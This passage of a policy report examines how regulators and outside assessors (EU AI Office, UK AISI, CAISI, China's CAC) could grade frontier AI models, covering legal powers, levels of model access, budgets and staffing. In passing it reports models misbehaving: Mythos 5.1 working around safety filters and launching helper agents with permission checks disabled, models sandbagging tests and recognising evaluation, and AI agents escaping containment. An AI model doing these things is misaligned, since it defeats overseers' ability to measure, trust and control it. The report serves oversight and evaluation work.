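The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, applies this duty to a model's whole life. Signatories promise to continue development only if the systemic risks are acceptable. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) distinguishes the duties that apply during development from the question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only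 internally. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would fit the Article 55 argument.

Article 55's reach may depend on what else the developer sells. The Commission treats everything built from one large pre-training run as a single model, so it could argue that its powers already cover an unreleased version of a released model. It would have more difficulty with a model from a new training run, and might never reach one that the developer kept for its own use. Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal use unless the developer built and uses the model solely for scientific research, but calls the question open. One of Pistillo's arguments relies on a rule that applies when the developer uses the system in the EU, so a company that ran it only in California could avoid that rule.

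The Commission has no secure right to test a new model before customers get it, which is when an assessor would need to assign a level. It can question a company about how it develops models it already sells. Urgent interim measures are its closest equivalent to a veto before release and may sometimes let it stop a launch, but they require initial evidence of a breach, and the Commission may be unable to test the model to get that evidence.

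### The UK's voluntary agreements

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, often tests models before release, but no statute gives it the right to. It cannot demand documents, require access, assign a safety level or delay a launch. Its access began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when leading developers made a political promise to let governments test their models before and after release.

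The promise was slow to take effect. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to their next models before release. By November 2024, the institute and its US counterpart had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch.

The UK government has since signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The OpenAI memorandum covers security, investment and the use of AI in public services, and provides for the company to share technical information with UK AISI. It is not legally binding, does not guarantee a minimum number of days for testing or access to a version without safeguards, and sets no penalty if the company withholds a model.

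Developers have reasons to cooperate anyway. UK AISI gives them skilled testing, and a good relationship with a government helps a company that wants to sell to it. With developers' consent, UK AISI can also test models, such as Astra, at a stage the EU's powers may not cover.

In September 2026, the newspaper City AM reported that the US government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models first. The UK had no legal right to test at the same time. The order of testing matters because the time before a launch is short. UK AISI had already run out of time to finish testing Astra as an agent. If a developer allowed five weeks for outside testing and US agencies used the 30 days provided for in Executive Order 14409, UK AISI would have five days left.

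The request shows that access based on consent also depends on governments that are not party to the agreement, even when developers act in good faith. A company may be entirely willing to work with UK AISI and still put its home government first, because that government can restrict its exports, as Anthropic learned in June. A British statute would give developers a legal duty to weigh against such a request, although an American company could still respond by delaying its British launch.

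The UK government promised such a law in the King's Speech of July 2024, with requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill in the House of Lords in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority, mainly to coordinate existing regulators, but private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

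### China's security assessment and filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements apply to most general chatbots.

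The procedure is legally a filing, but it works as approval. The company tests its service, or hires someone to do so, and sends the results, the test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials review the file and try the service themselves before the national office decides. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials questioned models at length and that some companies needed months to pass. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing.

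A technical document from February 2024, known as TC260-003, spelled out the tests, and a national standard largely took them over in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The main tests have numerical pass marks:

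- The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- From a set of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse, it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
- From another set of at least 500 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Any inspector can apply these pass marks, so the Chinese process is easier to repeat than a judgement about whether Astra is High or Critical.

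But the process does not grade dangerous capability. The tests assess a service's answers with its filters on, so a refusal counts as success even if the underlying model could give detailed help with a weapon. A 90% pass mark also suits offensive content better than mass harm. A service could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, but a single working recipe for a pathogen might be enough to cause a disaster.

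In TC260-003, Chinese regulators told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but they set no test for any of these dangers. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, proposes grading AI risks by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale of deployment. The framework is guidance, and filing does not depend on a grade.

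The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model with dangerous hacking abilities and use it internally without filing anything. If the laboratory later applied to launch a chatbot based on that model, the required tests would check its answers for forbidden content but would not measure how well the model could hack.

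## What access to a model an assessor needs

Chinese officials test a chatbot with its filters on, as customers will use it. The European Commission may ask for a model's weights. Both count as access, but they support very different conclusions about how dangerous the model is. A law or contract that promises an assessor access therefore has to settle several points:

- The version of the model: the assessor may get the finished product, one checkpoint or several, and needs to know which of them customers will use.
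- The depth of view: the assessor may see only the model's outputs, or also the reasoning text it writes before it answers, its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it handles a request) or its weights.
- Permission to fine-tune: the assessor may train the model further on chosen examples, as a determined misuser might.
- Versions without refusal training: developers call these "helpful-only" models. The assessor may also be able to switch off the filters.
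- Information: the developer may describe the training data, the safeguards and its own test results.
- Use inside the company: staff use a model before customers do, and the assessor may see logs and incident reports from that period or interview the staff.

An assessor given access only when a launch is near would miss some models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions two other models that the company has no plans to release publicly.

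### What each kind of access can prove

An assessor who watches a model write a working attack on a browser can conclude, without looking inside the model, that it has this ability. If the model fails, what the assessor can conclude depends on how much they could see and change.

| Access | Conclusion it can support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, with refusals and filters on | Whether customers can easily get dangerous help | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
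| Outputs, with refusals and filters off | The model has an ability, or standard tests do not bring it out | Abilities that better prompts, tools or training would bring out |
| Reasoning text | Whether a failure looks like a refusal, a mistake or a deliberate choice | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Log-probabilities and fine-tuning | How likely a particular answer is, and roughly how far a misuser could push the model | Hidden behaviour that the assessor's examples do not trigger |
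| Activations and gradients | Whether the model's internals show signs of abilities missing from its outputs | Whether researchers interpret those signs correctly |
| Weights | Whether the tested model matches the one on sale | Dangers that no known analysis detects |
| Records of internal use | How the model behaves in long, real work | Whether the records are complete |

Log-probabilities show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. Gradients show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's output.

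Log-probabilities matter because some dangerous behaviour is rare. If an assessor makes *n* attempts and sees no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 0.3% after a thousand attempts. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and starting helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outsider would need about 30,000 comparable attempts for a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs 0.01% of the time. With log-probabilities, assessors can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear, but only for answers they think to check.

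Researchers often sort access into black-box (outputs only), grey-box (a partial view of the internals) and white-box (a full view), but they apply the labels inconsistently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) counts reasoning text as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives it as an example of grey-box access. If a statute granted "grey-box access", the term would invite a dispute, so the statute should instead list what the assessor can access.

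### The three Access Levels

The EU's Code of Practice calls on developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to define it, each including everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, reasoning text, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model selects tokens, the filters' verdicts | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the assessor defines, full access to the filters |
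| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, design of the safeguards | Detailed test methods, settings of the deployed product | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
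| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Major jumps, especially when release depends on the result |

The paper matches its levels to the Code's three standards by combining the Code's text with what developers had already done. The Code requires developers to give outsiders the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their reasoning text, for monitoring after release. The paper infers that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risk is similar. It places fine-tuning and log-probabilities at AL2 because developers have provided each of these to outsiders before. It found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model, so it places that access at AL3, beyond the state of the art.

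This is one reading of the Code, and the paper acknowledges that others may disagree. It also makes practice look better than it is, because the AL2 examples come from separate occasions and do not show that any developer has offered everything in AL2 at once. Even AL1's 20 days are more than many evaluators get.

An external body that assigned binding levels would often need AL3 access, which the paper suggests for cases where the release of a much more capable model could depend on the assessor's findings. Nobody has tried this kind of access on a closed frontier model. The paper describes AL2 as clearly within developers' reach today.

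More of one kind of access can only sometimes make up for a lack of another. Access to log-probabilities can partly offset limited testing time, because the assessor needs fewer samples. But a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outputs, even with the entire training dataset.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade an audit by how much its conclusions depend on trusting the developer. They don't measure how dangerous the model is.

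| Level | Access | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs and reasoning text from several versions, filters on or off, a few internal documents | Usually a few weeks | The auditor found no glaring problems but took the company's statements largely on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, safety cases, samples of logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Months | The auditor checked the evidence directly but assumes that the unexamined parts are similar and that nobody is lying |
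| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years | The conclusion is very likely true unless the company has deceived the auditor with great sophistication |
| AAL-4, very high | Training data, weights, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if the company is actively trying to cheat |

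At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out undeclared training runs above an agreed size.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work from more demanding audits. The paper acknowledges that an AAL-1 audit cannot detect abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, or anything the company deliberately hides.

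AAL-1 is enough for an external body to assign a high safety level when a test reveals a dangerous ability, but it is a weak basis for assigning a low one. Once a level is binding, a developer can save a great deal of money by getting a lower one, so the body has less reason to trust the developer's statements than a tester the developer invited would. For a low level, the body would need at least the direct checks of AAL-2, including proof that the tested model is the one customers will use. It could do without much of the rest of AAL-2, such as a review of how the company is managed, because it is grading the model rather than the company.

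### When an assessor finds nothing

Suppose an assessor can see only the outputs of a finished product, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that the model could give real help with growing and handling a known pathogen. She asks it several hundred questions on the subject, and its answers would be of little use to a novice.

How far the result should reassure her depends on the test's miss rate, *m*, the chance that it fails to reveal an ability the model has. If *p* is her estimate before the test, and the test never finds an ability that isn't there, her estimate afterwards should be

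*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then answers poorly on a test for it. If the test misses the ability half the time, her estimate falls only to 25%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she could assign the lower safety level only if her estimate fell below 10%, which would require a miss rate under one in six. Deeper access lowers the miss rate by letting her rule out other explanations for the poor answers.

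A model may be able to answer a question but refuse, or give a deliberately vague answer. Testing a helpful-only version with the filters off largely rules this out as the reason for a low score. The model's reasoning text may also show whether it was avoiding the question or could not answer it. OpenAI counted Astra's refusals in biology as correct answers. With a helpful-only version, an assessor could test whether Astra would have answered those questions correctly.

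A model may give poor answers because the assessor's elicitation was weak, and better prompts or tools might have produced better ones. The developer's full test reports would show whether its own staff got more out of the model. Fine-tuning on relevant examples gives a firmer upper limit on what the model can do, though it may add new abilities instead of revealing ones the model already had. That difference hardly matters for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a misuser could train it in the same way. No level of access can completely rule out weak elicitation, since someone may later find a better method.

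*The model underperformed deliberately.* Researchers call this sandbagging. Reasoning text may expose it, though less reliably in a model that can control what it writes there, as Astra largely can. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at this. As a separate check, researchers can train a simple detector, known as a probe, to recognise patterns in a model's activations that accompany sandbagging. The evidence for such white-box methods comes from openly available models, so a negative result would make sandbagging a less likely explanation without ruling it out. Recent models also often suspect that someone is testing them, which weakens all evidence from behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked such suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2.

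The assessor may have tested a different model from the one deployed, either because the developer supplied an early checkpoint or because its servers switched to a weaker version when they were busy. Server logs, or a comparison of the tested weights with the deployed ones, would rule this out.

The assessor should start with the helpful-only version and the developer's own test reports, which place little burden on the developer and could be enough to assign a level. If the helpful-only version gives a novice real help, she can assign the higher level without access to the activations. She needs the deepest access only if the model keeps failing the capability tests.

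### What outside testers have received

In January 2026, outside testers mostly had to rely on a model's outputs, and developers decided how much access they got. Brundage and colleagues found that even the deepest pilots offered only testing through an API, some reasoning text, helpful-only versions of the model, limited documents, one staff interview and the company's assurances on particular points. For one METR evaluation, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results.

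External testers got more access when they tested safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, details of the filters' design and known weaknesses, and the scores the filters gave to individual messages. This access helps testers break the filters and so judge the residual risk, but it does not show what the model can do without the filters.

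Brundage and colleagues also list problems with the quality of access: very low request limits, faults that appeared only after hours of testing, and updates partway through an evaluation that invalidated earlier results. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the testers' questions, and such training could make later scores on those questions meaningless.

METR's work on Anthropic's models in 2026 gives the most detailed view of recent practice. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement also drew on earlier models and some information from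 Anthropic.

To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days, using an API that showed the model's reasoning. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

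That is more information than AL1 requires, in half the time, but most of it is evidence that the developer produced. Anthropic described METR's findings as "consistent with" its own conclusion that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. That is accurate, but METR had stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR (2026) repeated the caveat for Opus 5.5, which it also tested through an API for 10 business days. An external body that assigned levels would have to verify compliance with thresholds.

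An API would not be enough for this threshold, because an outsider could not check Anthropic's evidence without access to the company's internal information. Anthropic's main evidence was that its staff had used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them. Anthropic also measures how much AI speeds up its research, but redacts many of those indicators from its public reports. In one of its internal tests, a model must use an old snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved.

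In September, METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, based on API access and some information from Anthropic. In October, it completed a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using much more internal information. A developer can therefore give outside assessors access to internal information when it chooses to.

Governments have had less consistent access. UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although US organisations did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. OpenAI had let UK AISI test Astra, which it launched two days after Mythos 5.1. In October, the Trump administration dropped its request that developers not share new models with the institute before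 release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That removed an obstacle, but developers could still refuse access.

### Developers' objections

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, supports outside assessment but wants developers to decide when it happens and how deep it goes. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) advises them to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights. It says a version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", whereas Charnock and colleagues include such versions even at their lowest level of access.

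The Forum also prefers to test models that are on sale or nearly ready for sale, so that the findings reflect real conditions. This makes sense for judging residual risk, but a safety level depends on what the model can do without its safeguards, and refusals make that harder to measure.

The most serious objection to giving assessors access is that the weights could be stolen, and even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues reply that assessors rarely need to hold the weights. They can fine-tune a model or examine its activations through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work in the developer's offices. The developer might then watch the tests and learn to pass them, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer cannot observe. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried secure hardware that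 protects both sides, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

The work and computing power required are a weaker objection to giving assessors access. The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and the developer's staff must also set up the access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single member of staff to handle each assessment. Some of the most useful access needs little new work. For example, Anthropic's system card mentions a helpful-only version of the model that already exists during training.

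Leakage could harm the public as well as the developer. An assessor's notes might describe how to get past a model's filters, a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and someone who works with several developers might carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues expect that the protections other industries use for confidential material would deal with most of these risks. They may be right, but there has been no white-box testing on closed models to draw on.

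These objections are strong against handing over weights or complete training data, but weak against providing reasoning text, helpful-only versions and internal test reports. An external body could require the last three for every frontier model and ask for activations only when a low safety level depends on them. If a developer refused without good reason, the body could assign the higher level, applying Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that auditors draw an adverse inference. The developer could then choose between opening its model to closer inspection and accepting stricter safeguards. This approach works only if doubt leads to the higher level, so it would not help a government that had to prove danger, for example to defend an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

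## Staff, computing power and money

An assessor needs staff with the expertise to use its access to a model, and each danger requires different specialists. If a helpful-only model fails a biology test, for example, one person has to judge whether its answer was useless or nearly useful, and another has to judge whether better tools would have improved it.

| Danger | Specialists | US security clearance |
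|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Virologists, microbiologists and chemists with laboratory experience; researchers who can run trials with novices | Mostly unnecessary, except to use classified intelligence on real threats |
| Hacking | People who find and exploit software flaws; engineers who build realistic networks to attack | Necessary for the government's classified tests, but not for most others |
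| Autonomy and automated AI research | Engineers who have trained large models; researchers who study models' internals | Mostly unnecessary |
| All of these | Elicitation specialists, statisticians, security staff, lawyers | Depends on the material they handle |

The need for staff with security clearances is clearest in tests for nuclear weapons risks, because US law classifies information about the weapons' design. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects CAISI to develop such tests with agencies that already have the expertise, such as the Department of Energy. CAISI could then rely on those agencies' cleared specialists and keep most of its own work unclassified.

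Requiring clearance also narrows the pool of recruits, since the US government grants it almost only to citizens. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, required US citizenship for a research scientist post at CAISI. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals, so a citizenship requirement excludes many of the people with the most relevant experience.

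### Current budgets and headcounts

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million, or $15 million in fiscal 2026 with part of a loan | 20 to 30 full-time in March 2026 |
| UK AISI | £60 million (about $80 million), plus a share of a new £120 million | Over 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | Over 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, before an expansion of 38 |

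CAISI had $10 million or $15 million for fiscal 2026, depending on whether you count a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the year. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. IFP adds half the loan to the appropriation and gets $15 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives only the $10 million. That figure is probably the better guide now, because fiscal 2026, the loan's last year, ended on 30 September.

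The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds UK AISI. To maintain current operations, DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years. If it spread the money over the three financial years from 2027/28, UK AISI would have £100 million a year. At the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million), the original £60 million is eight times CAISI's appropriation.

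Headcount is a better measure of the EU AI Office's resources than money. Agence Europe gives staff figures for the office and its safety unit, where most staff have technical backgrounds. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies as the office's new powers took effect. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommends 160 supervisory staff by 2030, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even if all 38 new people joined the safety unit, it would have about half that number.

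### What a larger centre would cost

In May 2026, IFP estimated what CAISI would need to do everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. IFP interviewed people at leading evaluation organisations, compared its staffing estimates with those of bodies such as UK AISI, and built up the budget in steps:

1. The salary for each post is $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington in 2025.
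2. Multiplying by 1.8, the ratio in NIST's own accounts, covers the other costs of employing someone. The all-in cost is about $350,000.
3. Four teams cost $52 million together: $3.5 million to bring AI expertise into government, $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, $13.7 million to monitor the field and run the tests, and $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry.
4. Leadership and support staff come on top, at one for every six to ten technical staff.
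5. Overhead adds 10% to the cost of staff. Outside contracts then add 10% of that larger sum, and computing adds 8%.

The result is up to $84 million a year for an "equipped" centre. If *S* is the cost of all staff, steps 4 and 5 give

*S* × 1.10 × 1.18 = $84 million,

so *S* is about $65 million, enough for roughly 185 people. Computing gets $5.7 million. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million, which on the same arithmetic pays for about 57 people and $1.8 million of computing. It could run basic tests for the gravest risks but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. The president's request for fiscal 2027, $27 million, is close to this smaller version.

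An agency that assigned safety levels would not need all of IFP's teams. Developing and running tests accounts for $38.3 million of the $52 million. With the same proportion of support, contracts and computing, this work would cost about $62 million. But IFP left out the staff a regulator would need to judge whether a developer's safeguards suit its model's level, inspect its records or defend decisions at hearings, because CAISI has no power to make binding decisions.

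IFP may also have overestimated how long tests last. It expects most tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so that engineers can build them and then move on to other work. But Astra alone made one of OpenAI's hacking tests useless and cast doubt on two of its biology tests, so an assessor would probably have to keep its test developers permanently.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious centre, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. If the low and high budgets correspond to the low and high headcounts, the centre would spend $840,000 to just over $1 million a year per member of technical staff, more than twice IFP's all-in figure. The figure is higher partly because it includes the cost of support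 staff, and partly because the centre would also do basic safety research, warn the president of emergencies and run a computing facility secure enough to hold model weights.

Under the proposal, 40% to 60% of staff would do technical research and 25% to 35% would do security work, such as attacking models to see how someone might misuse them. The centre would take more than 18 months to reach full capacity, so if a law passed in early 2027, the centre would not be fully ready before the second half of 2028.

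Other estimates fall in the same range. Mahmood asks for $50 million to $100 million a year. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) asks for at least $100 million. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants $100 million or close to it, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. None of these budgets is large for a government. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to testing AI as the UK does.

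### Comparison with nuclear and drug regulators

The US agencies that decide whether nuclear plants can operate and new drugs can be sold are far bigger. In fiscal 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a budget of about $940 million and about 2,900 staff, and industry fees covered more than four-fifths of its costs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a budget of about $7 billion, nearly half of it from fees. Its drug centre employed roughly 6,000 people before the government cut about 3,500 posts across the FDA in 2025.

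The NRC had 31 staff for each of the 94 power reactors it oversaw. The drug centre receives about 150 full applications a year for new medicines or new versions of existing ones, which works out to 40 staff per application. To compare the AI bodies on a similar basis, we assume that six leading developers each make four major releases a year.

| Body | Staff counted | Per developer | Per major release |
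|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 20 to 30 | 3 to 5 | About 1 |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | 40 | 7 | Under 2 |
| UK AISI, technical staff | 100 | 17 | 4 |
| IFP's limited centre | 57 | 10 | 2 |
| IFP's equipped centre | 185 | 31 | 8 |

UK AISI's record suggests that the assumption of 24 releases a year is somewhat high for one body's workload. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time of DSIT's annual report for 2025/26, an average of about one a month since its launch in November 2023. At that rate, its current technical staff would amount to about eight people for each model tested in a year. But many of those staff do research instead of testing, and the institute was smaller in its first years.

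IFP's equipped centre would have as many staff per developer as the NRC has per reactor, but this is a coincidence and does not show that 185 people are enough. The NRC's staff also oversee nuclear fuel, waste and medical sources, and the drug centre's staff also monitor medicines already on sale, approve generic versions and inspect factories, so the number of people working on one reactor or application is much lower than the overall ratio.

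FDA reviewers mostly examine trials that the company has run, whereas an AI assessor has to run many tests itself because it cannot assume that the developer's tests drew out the model's full ability. It therefore needs more staff per product. However, it can repeat most software tests overnight at little cost, while a drug trial takes years.

Yearly averages also understate how many staff an assessor would need at its busiest times. The FDA takes about ten months to complete a standard drug review after accepting the application. Doing eight staff-years of work in four weeks would take about 100 people. An assessor responsible for both Mythos 5.1 and Astra, which were released two days apart, would have needed its largest teams for both at the same time.

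### Pay, hiring and departures

Almost everyone who writes about CAISI wants it to have more money. It cannot assign levels with $10 million, which would pay for 28 people and no computing at IFP's all-in cost per person. But money alone would not solve the staffing problem, because federal law limits how CAISI can spend it.

Mahmood reports that pay on the main federal scale cannot exceed $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses, while median software engineers at AI companies earn over $500,000. Matching that median for all 185 staff of IFP's equipped centre would add about $56 million a year in pay. Congress could easily afford this, but the pay caps forbid it for most posts. However, NIST has special pay scales for senior scientists, and the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, can approve higher pay for critical positions.

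The UK's experience suggests that an agency can recruit good people without matching industry pay. UK AISI has attracted top technical staff on lower salaries than the private sector offers, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Early access to unreleased models is probably part of the attraction. In the US, the Tech Force, a programme of one- to two-year technical posts in government, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for 1,000 places. Expressing interest takes little effort, however, and few of these people are likely to have tested a frontier model.

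Hiring procedures are another obstacle. Applicants for the research scientist post had to use the federal jobs site, where reviewers read only the first two pages of a résumé. A special authority lets agencies skip many of the usual steps for AI posts until 2028, but Mahmood argues that attracting suitable candidates remains the harder part. CAISI also takes guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

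An agency that assigns safety levels should keep the rule that can require federal staff to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The rule deters recruits, as Mahmood points out, but an assessor who owned shares in a developer would gain or lose money depending on the level she assigned. Mahmood also proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs, which creates the same conflict of interest. These experts could help build tests, but they should not grade models made by their employer or its rivals.

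Approved posts can stay empty, as they have at the EU AI Office. When it had about 125 staff, the Office had hired researchers from Google and UK AISI but was still looking for a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The adviser would evaluate general-purpose models, the job closest to assigning safety levels.

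CAISI has had trouble keeping senior staff. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre, which would be at least a tenth of its 20 to 30 staff. A larger budget could pay for replacements, but they would need time to learn the work, and political control of the centre might deter people from joining.

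The shortage of money is also partly a choice by the executive branch. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that managers can redirect roughly 70% of it. Funding the equipped centre would take about 11% of that redirectable portion and leave less for NIST's other laboratories. The Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-off expenses, typically tens of millions of dollars a year.

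UK AISI has the largest budget of the three bodies and has solved much of its recruitment problem, so it is the best case for judging what more money would achieve. It still could not finish testing Astra and got no early access to Mythos 5.1. Money is the first constraint for CAISI, but access and time matter more for a body that already has 100 technical staff.

### Computing power for tests

Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 leading chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, a year's rental would cost $3.4 million for 128 chips and $13.5 million for 512. IFP's $5.7 million would pay for about 217 chips for a year, towards the lower end of that range.

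Security is the expensive part, because an assessor that runs a model on its own chips has to protect the weights from foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants a core facility cut off from outside networks and built to resist attacks by the most capable governments. It argues that no existing data centre or AI laboratory meets this standard.

The US government has little secure computing power to lend. In 2025, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 H100 chips for classified work, less than a quarter of the number in the smallest cluster in the estimate. Its chief data officer said he knew of no one else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks.

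An assessor can avoid most of this expense by testing on the developer's servers. But the developer then controls how much computing power the assessor gets and may see the test questions, so the assessor cannot run classified nuclear tests this way. An assessor could reasonably use the developer's servers for most tests, with a legal right to enough computing power, and build a small secure site for the few it cannot run there.

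A cheaper option is for developers to provide credits, which let a customer use their models without paying. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, is to receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than three years of UK AISI's planned budget before the increase. Accepting credits poses little difficulty for a laboratory that uses AI to detect outbreaks, but a developer could withdraw them from an assessor after an unwelcome decision. A statute could instead oblige developers to provide the computing power for any assessment the law requires.

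### Testing with AI agents

AI agents can already do part of the work. According to IFP, evaluators have to try different tools and set-ups to bring out a model's full ability, then read through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether a wrong answer came from the model or a faulty question. Agents can do both much faster. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to hold long conversations with the model under test and another to score the transcripts.

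Other parts of an assessment still need people. For example, only a trial with human novices can directly measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. AI agents can also escape, as in the Hugging Face breach, so an assessor that used them to run hacking tests would need the same containment as a developer.

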